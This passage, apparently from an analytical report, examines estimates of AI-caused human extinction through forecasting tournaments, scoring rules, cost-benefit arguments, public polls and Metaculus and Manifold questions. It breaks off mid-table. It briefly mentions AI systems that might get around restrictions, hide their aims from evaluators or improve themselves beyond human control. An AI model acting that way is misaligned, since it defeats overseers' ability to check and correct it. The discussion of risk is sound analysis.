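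That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same person about aliens. They also read the tournament's written rationales and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. The answers varied accordingly. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

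### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That is only weak evidence about whether the forecasts were accurate, because it would occur 37% of the time if the true chance was 1% and 90% of the time if it was 0.1%.

A judge who wants to do better needs a standard, such as rejecting a correct forecast of 1% no more than 5% of the time and an incorrect one at least 80% of the time.

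| True chance, if 1% is wrong | Forecasts needed | Events expected if 1% is right | Events expected if it is wrong | Judge rejects 1% if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 1.1 | 5.5 | four or more happen |
| 0.1% | 473 | 4.7 | 0.5 | no more than one happens |

For the second row, the chance of seeing no more than one event when 1% is right is

0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 0.0086 + 0.0412 = 0.0498

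which is just under 5%. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% in the same way would take about 4,700 forecasts. The events also have to be independent, so a hundred forecasts about the same war would count for much less than a hundred. Human extinction can happen only once, so all of these cases would have to come from other subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a much more pessimistic calculation. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, judges would need about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score, both standard formulas for grading forecasts. The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck on the other events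 hides the difference.

A track record could reveal such a bias, although they conclude that it couldn't. A judge can look only at the forecasts where the cautious forecaster said 1%. Those events would happen about half as often as predicted, and roughly 2,000 such forecasts would be enough to show this at the standard used above. Since they make up a hundredth of the total, 200,000 forecasts overall would be enough. A forecaster who says 1% about one-in-a-million events is even easier to detect, because 299 such forecasts with no event would be strong evidence against 1%. Checking small probabilities is therefore laborious but possible where similar events keep occurring. The bigger obstacle for AI is the lack of similar events.

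The two also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, and it rewards reporting the mean of the values a forecaster considers possible. If a forecaster thinks the risk is somewhere between one in a million and 1%, with each tenfold range equally likely, the median is 0.01% but the mean is about 0.11%.

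However, 0.11% is the correct figure for someone with those beliefs to use in a decision, because it gives the worst possibilities their due weight. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to consider why forecasts might be too low, saying that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for justifying a law, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

### Whether the claims can be falsified

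Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, thinks the predictions fail a basic test of science because they aren't falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News.

"AI will kill everyone by 2036" passes this test, since anyone alive in 2037 could refute it, but "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" fails because survival, which it rates 90% likely, wouldn't refute it. The superforecasters' 0.03% fails for the same reason, so the test doesn't favor low estimates over high ones. Testing either figure would require many such forecasts, so Khlaaf's objection again depends on the lack of similar cases.

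Her objection is stronger against the reasoning behind the high estimates. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, but that laws and controls on supplies keep people from making the weapons. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Both facts should make extinction somewhat less likely. Soares replies that an AI able to improve itself would find methods humans cannot imagine. If that reply works against every obstacle, no evidence about laboratories or weapons can lower his estimate.

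Researchers can test other parts of the argument by checking whether models get around restrictions, hide their aims from evaluators or improve themselves without human help. If they repeatedly found none of these, that would count against Soares. Xing wants regulation to rest on "measurable consequences and measurable evidence", but someone who believes there is no second attempt can't wait until a catastrophe can be measured. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty at the start of their essay.

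Some of the claims are also too vague to test. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a common formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He says "AI" is too loose a name for a hazard, and asks what could be as bad as extinction. The tournament avoided the second problem by counting survivors, but statements on social media rarely do. Even critics can get the details wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, yet she restates his "next decade" as "by 2030".

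### The case for giving a number anyway

People who defend subjective probabilities use them to express how strongly someone expects an event, so they don't think the event has to be repeatable. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* includes the examples of whether people will land on Mars before 2050 and whether AI will destroy humanity this century. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't have to describe how much information lies behind it. Someone could say 50% about both a fair coin and a boxing match between two strangers, even though one good tip would change only the boxing estimate.

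Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about this. They accept that people can have such probabilities but deny that these particular ones should guide governments. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses their point when it accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their beliefs.

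A better reply is that governments have to decide something, and any decision gives the risk some weight. In an invented example, a safety rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive now, at a deliberately low $1 million each, extinction would cost $8,300 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the risk *p* satisfies

0.1 × *p* × $8,300 trillion > $0.1 trillion, so *p* > 0.012%

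A minister who accepts these assumptions but rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly treating the risk as less than about one in 8,000. If a worldwide ban would cost $100 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk, the break-even point would rise to 2.4%. The rule is worth its cost at both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% and Hinton's of 10%, but the ban is worth its cost only at Hinton's. A decision-maker may therefore need to know only whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

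Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the other inputs. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost by restricting AI, or even be sure that a restriction would reduce the risk. They also see no way to quantify the harm of limiting people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject. These are good objections to treating the calculation as precise, but they don't remove the need to choose whether to restrict AI. Leaving it unrestricted also exposes people to a risk they may not accept.

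People who decline to give a probability can still imply one. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) quotes Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who called such estimates "just guessing" but said the risk is "not zero". That could mean 40% or one in a billion, but she also thinks the danger deserves the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests she means more than one in a billion. Someone who calls the risk too speculative to consider is in practice treating it as close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had described her 15% estimate as optimistic. They would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower, or about 0.015%.

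Ranges can convey some of what a single figure leaves out. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but considers the mean misleading because the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Conditional forecasts are also informative, because the gap between the 2026 panel's answers for slow and rapid progress shows how much the median expert thought speed mattered, even if both numbers were too high.

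Forecasters can also make predictions about nearer events. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60% chance that AI will cause an accident with a thousand deaths by 2035, and a sceptic gives 5%. If the accident happens, the evidence favours the pessimist by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock, asks AI forecasters about losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks the smaller losses may provide evidence about the larger ones. The project currently puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

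Past statements about AI progress can be checked in the same way. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting since 2019, at each new generation of GPT models, that AI would become any more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of milestones are useful, provided the milestone matters. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which stood at 96%. They agreed only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. A forecaster who is right about exams, or even about accidents, could still be wrong about whether AI would kill everyone.

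### What each side would do about it

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. They group these under resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reports of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to make biological attacks harder, including those by attackers who don't use AI.

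They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think a few closely guarded models would create single points of failure, and that the safeguards would soon fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They don't rule out precaution, but they ask for stronger justification when a restriction targets a harm that has not yet occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process.

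In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor do accept cost-benefit analysis for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries. Governments still did not prepare adequately. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those numbers well grounded, unlike forecasts of AI extinction, because pandemics have happened before.

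The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects treating speculative risks as a separate category. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, told CNN that superintelligence is coming "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". For people who share his view, uncertainty is a reason to restrict development early, because a mistaken pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This argument still requires the probability of extinction to be more than tiny, since otherwise it would justify banning almost anything that someone could imagine ending the world.

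Uncertainty also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can claim. In a 2024 essay, they wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a confident judgement about a quantity they consider impossible to estimate. They later gave reasons, such as the danger of relying on a few models. They also recommend cautiously promoting competition and the open release of models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Whether the benefits outweigh that risk depends on how likely such a superintelligence is.

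## What the general public expects

Pollsters rarely ask the public for the probability that AI will end humanity. They usually ask how concerned people are about it, or whether they think it is likely. Neither answer gives a probability of extinction by 2050, because a person can be very concerned about a 2% risk, and someone who calls extinction likely may expect it in five hundred years.

Many of the figures come from YouGov, a polling firm with a standing panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. For one poll in April 2023, it drew a random sample from a large government survey, chose panel members who resembled the people in that sample, and weighted their answers by age, education, past vote and other traits. Because panel members didn't sign up to answer questions about AI in particular, self-selection should distort these results much less than it did those of the Harvard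 audience.

### Concern about extinction

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has repeated the question several times since.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
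| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The November 2023 figures come from YouGov (2023), the late 2024 low from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and both 2025 readings from YouGov (2025).

Earlier questions in the first poll may have alarmed people. YouGov had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about a pause that technology leaders wanted because of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints, YouGov ran the second April poll with the pause question moved to the end and the intelligence question removed. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10% did. The total was still 46%, so the earlier questions don't explain the result.

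People were more concerned about extinction when the question named a cause. Early in the second poll, before any causes were mentioned, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later in the same poll, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have been concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons after saying they weren't concerned about extinction. AI researchers were similarly inconsistent when they rated losing control of AI as more dangerous than AI advances in general. Asking only about AI probably raises the concern that the question is meant to measure.

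Concern was highest just after the technology leaders' open letter, fell by ten points by the end of 2024, and had risen back to 43% by June 2025. The smaller polls have margins of error of 3 or 4 points, so two of them must differ by about six points before the difference clearly exceeds chance. The drop after 2023 is large enough, while the rise between March and June 2025 is borderline.

In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people about the broader possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. After the break-ins of the summer and Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

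The 43% and 73% figures are not directly comparable, because Quinnipiac's question is much easier to say yes to than YouGov's. A person who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone can still agree that it "could potentially threaten" survival. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm. That share had hardly changed since March, which suggests that the summer's news did not transform opinion about AI in general. Concern about extinction may still have grown, as YouGov's later figures for liberals and conservatives, given below, suggest.

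### Belief that extinction is likely

Polls about likelihood vary even more, largely because pollsters have used very different words.

| Date and sample | Statement or risk | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens | AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | 44% |
| April 2023, 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
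| October 2025, 1,770 adults | It is somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |

The 53% comes from a poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* says most Americans think AI will destroy humanity "one day", but the poll's statement gave no date and did not define "destroy". Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the article, says he would have answered mostly as the majority did, but he describes a "dystopian nightmare" of scams and fabricated content that most people would presumably survive.

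Respondents to the Yahoo poll also accepted conflicting statements. The poll found that 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Since the two shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample called both likely. Some of them may have agreed with whatever statements YouGov gave them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "quite possible", which would make their answers consistent. Either way, the poll doesn't show that most Americans expect to be wiped out.

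*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the online magazine The Argument, reports a share half as large, 27%. The magazine's poll asked about humanity going extinct, which is harder to take figuratively. It also surveyed registered voters instead of all adults, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

The 63% comes from a poll by the London firm Public First for the news organisation Politico, and it combines three answers. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes all three groups as afraid. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei called for slower development, so public concern was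 probably near a peak.

### A probability by a date

None of these polls asked people for a percentage chance of extinction by 2050. The closest is the second April 2023 poll in the table, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A straight line between those two figures, which correspond to 2033 and 2073, gives a rough estimate of about 15% for 2050.

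Politico's poll set no deadline, but its results allow a rough estimate of the average. If the 17% who called destruction almost certain meant at least a 90% chance, the mean for all adults would be at least 15%, even if everyone else said zero. That is close to the 18.2% mean that AI Impacts got from researchers, though its question also covered disempowerment. The median American in Politico's poll saw a "moderate" risk, which has no agreed percentage.

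Asking people directly for numbers is also unreliable, because their answers depend on the format of the question. Changing the format cut the public's median estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a wider gap than the one between the superforecasters and Yudkowsky. A person who can give either answer depending on the format probably has no settled probability in mind. Members of the public also answered questions alongside the 2026 expert panel, but none was about extinction.

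### AI among other feared causes

Comparing AI with other dangers avoids some of these difficulties, because any general tendency to say "concerned" affects every item on the list. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick the causes they thought most likely, up to three, from a longer list (YouGov, 2025).

| Cause | Concerned, April 2023 | Among three likeliest, August 2025 |
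|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI came fifth both times. (In 2023, world war, which the table leaves out, tied with nuclear weapons at 66%.) Rethink Priorities asked people for the single most likely cause and estimated that about 4% would name AI, fewer than would name any of the other four specific threats it offered.

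The public therefore ranks the dangers differently from the participants in the 2022 tournament, who gave AI the highest extinction risk of any hazard. People may be thinking of the disasters they know most about. Nuclear weapons have killed people in two cities, and most of those polled had just lived through a pandemic. All three comparisons predate the events of summer 2026, so AI may have moved up the public's ranking since.

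The figures for alien invasion help show how firm the other concerns are. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending the human race, and a quarter called it at least somewhat likely, but only 2% chose aliens when YouGov limited people to three causes in 2025. Without a limit, it is easy to express concern about one more item on a list. When choices were limited, AI kept about a third of its share and nuclear war kept most of its own, which suggests that concern about AI is firmer than concern about aliens but much less firm than concern about nuclear war.

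### Differences between groups

#### Age

Young adults are the most worried. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In August 2025, 21% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

Much of this age gap has little to do with AI. In the 2023 poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about human extinction in general, against 29% of the oldest group. Younger adults were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and aliens. They were no more concerned than older people about nuclear weapons or world war, so they weren't simply concerned about everything. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over.

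#### Knowledge and use of AI

People who say they know more about AI, or who use it more, are more worried. Nanji reports that in late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

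Knowledge may not be the cause, though. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood very well what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. People who say they understand AI well therefore tend to be young, and young people worry more about extinction anyway. People also rated their own knowledge. Having worked in the technology industry is a somewhat more objective measure, and it made almost no difference in early 2026, when 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of everyone.

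YouGov's tables for August 2025 break down answers by income but not by education. Among people with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 21% named AI as a likely cause, compared with 15% of those below $50,000. Only 242 people were in the richer group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Men and women differed by one percentage point.

#### Party

Americans on the left and right began with about the same level of concern, but several polls from 2026 have the left ahead.

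| Date | Measure | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| August 2025 | AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending the human race | 46% | 37% |
| 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
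| September 2026 | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% |

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison over time because it covers similar groups and the same subject in both years. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives. National concern must therefore have risen too, unless moderates became much less worried. The last row, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), compares Democrats with Republicans. It covers AI risks of every kind, so the wide gap may come from worries about jobs or misinformation.

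The August 2025 row may look like an exception because respondents could pick only three causes. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans with more choices for AI.

An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, whose podcast featured Soares, measured Americans' worry about 16 possible harms from AI and found little sign of a political divide. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, but political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. All the demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Either the divide opened mostly after October 2025, or people are divided about extinction but the difference disappears when it is averaged with 15 other harms. The Blaze points out that the parties' leaders have moved apart, with Bernie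 Sanders proposing to ban superintelligence and Donald Trump rejecting the idea. Voters may be following them, but these polls can't show whether they are.

Even in September 2026, 17% of each side gave Politico's pollster the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

#### Country

Politico extended its September poll to Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says that more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The share was close to two thirds in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. All of these countries are rich and Western, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in most of the world.

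### Why so few people treat it as a priority

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% held the belief without ranking AI that high, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5.5% of all other voters. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere between 4% and 11%.

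Part of the explanation is that some people don't mean what they say, or don't mean it firmly. The answers about aliens and the conflicting answers to Yahoo suggest this, as do two results from April 2023. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Many people express concern when a pollster brings up extinction, but most don't seem to worry about it day to day.

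Acquiescence can't explain all of these results. In 2023, 44% of people called extinction by AI likely, but only 25% said the same of aliens. If people simply agreed with any disaster a pollster named, those figures would be about equal. Politico offered several levels of risk, which gives people who tend to agree no obvious answer, and most still chose "moderate" or higher.

Distance in time also explains some of the gap. More than twice as many people in the Rethink Priorities poll expected extinction within 50 years as within 10. In YouGov's second April poll, 51% thought humanity was likely to end within a thousand years from any cause, and 18% thought it was likely to do so within the next decade. A voter who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2200 can reasonably care more about immediate problems, such as paying rent. But distance doesn't explain every voter's priorities. If the 9% who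 saw a real danger within ten years still held that view in 2026, most of them can't have ranked AI among their top two issues, because only about 2% of voters both held the belief and gave AI that priority.

People might also believe in the danger and feel unable to do anything about it. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, writes that some threats are so big that people "simply act as if they aren’t there". His impressions of people going about their lives in London fit this explanation and indifference equally well. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and this distrust may add to the feeling of helplessness.

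Polls on policy are evidence against powerlessness as a general explanation. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Of the same respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People who thought nothing could help would have little reason to choose these answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

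People can support a policy in a poll without giving anything up, and even so, not everyone who sees a risk does. In April 2023, YouGov tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, including one that mentioned the benefits critics feared losing. Between 57% and 61% of Americans backed the pause under each wording. In September 2026, Politico made respondents choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for further benefits, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause. In the other five countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

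Many people may also have a different danger in mind from the one that alarms Yudkowsky or Hinton. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone in the first group might think of the danger as crime or war and name that instead when a pollster asks for priorities. The Argument's test is also strict, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, counts as not prioritising it.

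Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls had long found that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His own polling offers some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. Extinction, unlike gradual job losses, would leave voters no time to react, so on Jain's account a smaller AI disaster would probably have to happen before opinion shifted.

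## Low forecasts and gloomy comments on prediction platforms

Prediction websites accept forecasts from anyone who joins, unlike pollsters, who look for a cross-section of the public. Two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, host many questions about human extinction, and users comment below the questions. On Metaculus, people enter a probability and earn a score when the question resolves. On Manifold, a prediction market, they trade shares in the answer using a play currency called mana. If a "yes" share pays 1 mana when the event happens and sells for 0.14, the price implies a 14% chance.

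### The extinction questions on Metaculus

The busiest question is Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which covers extinction from any cause. In November 2025 it had 374 comments and a median forecast of 1% from about 1,700 forecasters. The median was also 1% around the start of 2025, when the site showed a range of 0.1% to 8%.

A second question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, by the user lbiii (2024), covers AI alone and borrows its threshold from the 2022 tournament. A third, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, counts from the arrival of AGI. The user will_aldred (2024) opened it in July 2024.

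| Question | Date of reading | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | November 2025 | 1% | about 1,700 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | October 2025 | 2% | 76 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | October 2024 | 1% | 70 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | October 2025 | 2% | 142 |

These medians don't fit together well. AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined, and the looser threshold of 5,000 people explains little of the difference. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts from the two sites, points out that a species reduced to that size would probably die out anyway. The AGI forecast also conflicts with the first one. If AGI is 90% likely to arrive by 2095, a 2% chance of extinction within five years of its arrival adds up to a 1.8% risk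 by 2100, which is more than the 1% forecast for all causes.

Different people answer each question, and with only 70 or 140 forecasters, a few newcomers can move the median. The AGI question stood at 7% in the LessWrong post, apparently in early 2025, between the dates of the table's 1% and 2% readings. Forecasts this small are better read as "a few percent or less" than as exact figures.

None of the three questions has 2050 as its deadline. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* mentions the year, but it covers reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. The median of 89 forecasters was 5%, so they expected AGI or a major conflict first, and humanity could survive either. The extinction question for 2100 is more useful. At a constant yearly risk, its 1% forecast converts to about 0.34% by 2050, almost the same as the 0.3%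 that the superforecasters gave for all causes in 2022.

#### Catastrophe and extinction

Metaculus users are much gloomier about disasters that leave survivors. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a median of 33% for a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, at some point this century. If that happened, the median forecast gave AI a 40% chance of being the cause, and gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 50% chance of killing at least 95% of people. Multiplying the three gives

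0.33 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 6.6%

for the near-destruction of humanity by AI. Losing 95% of the population would still leave about 400 million people, and another Metaculus question put the chance of extinction after such a fall at 40%. That brings the result down to 2.6%. The product is still above 1%, but the gap is modest for four questions with different respondents. On the 50% question, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 15% to 87.5%.

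On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares Metaculus with the 2022 tournament. That summer, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, and the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Alexander suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with members of the online rationalist community, many of whom were already worried about existential risk. A year later, the Metaculus forecasts had risen from 30% to 38% for a catastrophe from any cause, and from 6% to 15% for one caused by AI.

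Metaculus has also published a second kind of forecast, which gives more weight to users with better track records. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists both forecasts of the chance that the population will fall by more than 95% by 2100. The ordinary forecast was 12.16% and the weighted one 3.66%. Users with better records were evidently less pessimistic than the rest, though those records come almost entirely from questions about the near future.

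AI accounts for nearly all of that 3.66%. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the person who created the question series in 2018, lists the weighted forecasts for each cause in September 2023. The chance of nearly wiping out humanity was 3.39% for AI, 0.07% for engineered pathogens and 0.06% for nuclear war. The AI figure had been 1.56% in June 2022, so even the weighted forecast more than doubled over a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

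### How a low median hides a pessimistic minority

In October 2024, the question about extinction five years after AGI had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. Suppose 85% of the forecasters said 1% and the other 15% said 82%. The median is then 1%, and the mean is

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 82% = 13.15%

which matches the published figures to within rounding. Other splits match them too.

| Share who are pessimists | Each pessimist's forecast | Everyone else's forecast | Median | Mean |
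|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 82% | 1% | 1% | 13.2% |
| 25% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 13.3% |
| 40% | 31.5% | 1% | 1% | 13.2% |

The first row describes a small group that is nearly certain of extinction, and the last describes a large group that thinks survival is more likely than not. Both are consistent with the published mean and median. If every forecast had equal weight, at least nine of the 70 people must have forecast above 1%, because even eight answers of 100% would not lift the mean to 13.2%. At most half can have done so, or the median would be above 1%.

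Some of the high answers may be careless or meant as jokes. Answers to the question about reaching 2050 without AGI or a major conflict are similarly skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a high answer to that question doesn't require a fear of extinction.

Anyone reading the comments instead of the median may see mostly the minority. With 374 comments for about 1,700 forecasters, at least 78% of the forecasters on the 2100 question had written nothing, even if no one commented twice. The AGI question had 11 comments for 142 forecasters, so at least 92% were silent. If the 15% who are pessimists were ten times as likely to comment as the others, they would write 64% of the comments:

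(0.15 × 10) ÷ (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1) = 0.64

The factor of ten is invented, but some such difference is plausible, because a person who puts the risk at 82% has a more urgent reason to comment than a person who puts it at 1%. Sceptics who find the subject absurd may also comment more than people who enter 2%, so the most frequent commenters could come from both extremes.

Pessimists who know about the low medians don't necessarily defer to them. Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results, but that is still several times the AI experts' 3%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* says that its author usually believes whatever Metaculus says. Because the published forecasts on this subject contradict one another, it instead gives a personal estimate of 50% for an existential catastrophe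 from AI by 2100, which the author calls poorly thought out. A reader replied that people interested in existential risk are more likely to forecast it. If so, even the low medians come from a crowd that is more worried than average.

### What the commenters argue

Comments show the reasons people give for their views, but not how common those views are. Under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a user called jack argued, apparently in 2023, that a 14% chance was not absurd. He chained together five forecasts from Metaculus to show how someone could reach an estimate above a few percent.

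| Step | Forecast | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A weak form of AGI exists by the start of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Superintelligence follows within three years | 48% | 24% |
| The transition to a world with superintelligence goes badly | 50% | 12% |
| An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | 75% | 9% |
| Humanity dies out after a fall of 95% | 40% | 3.6% |

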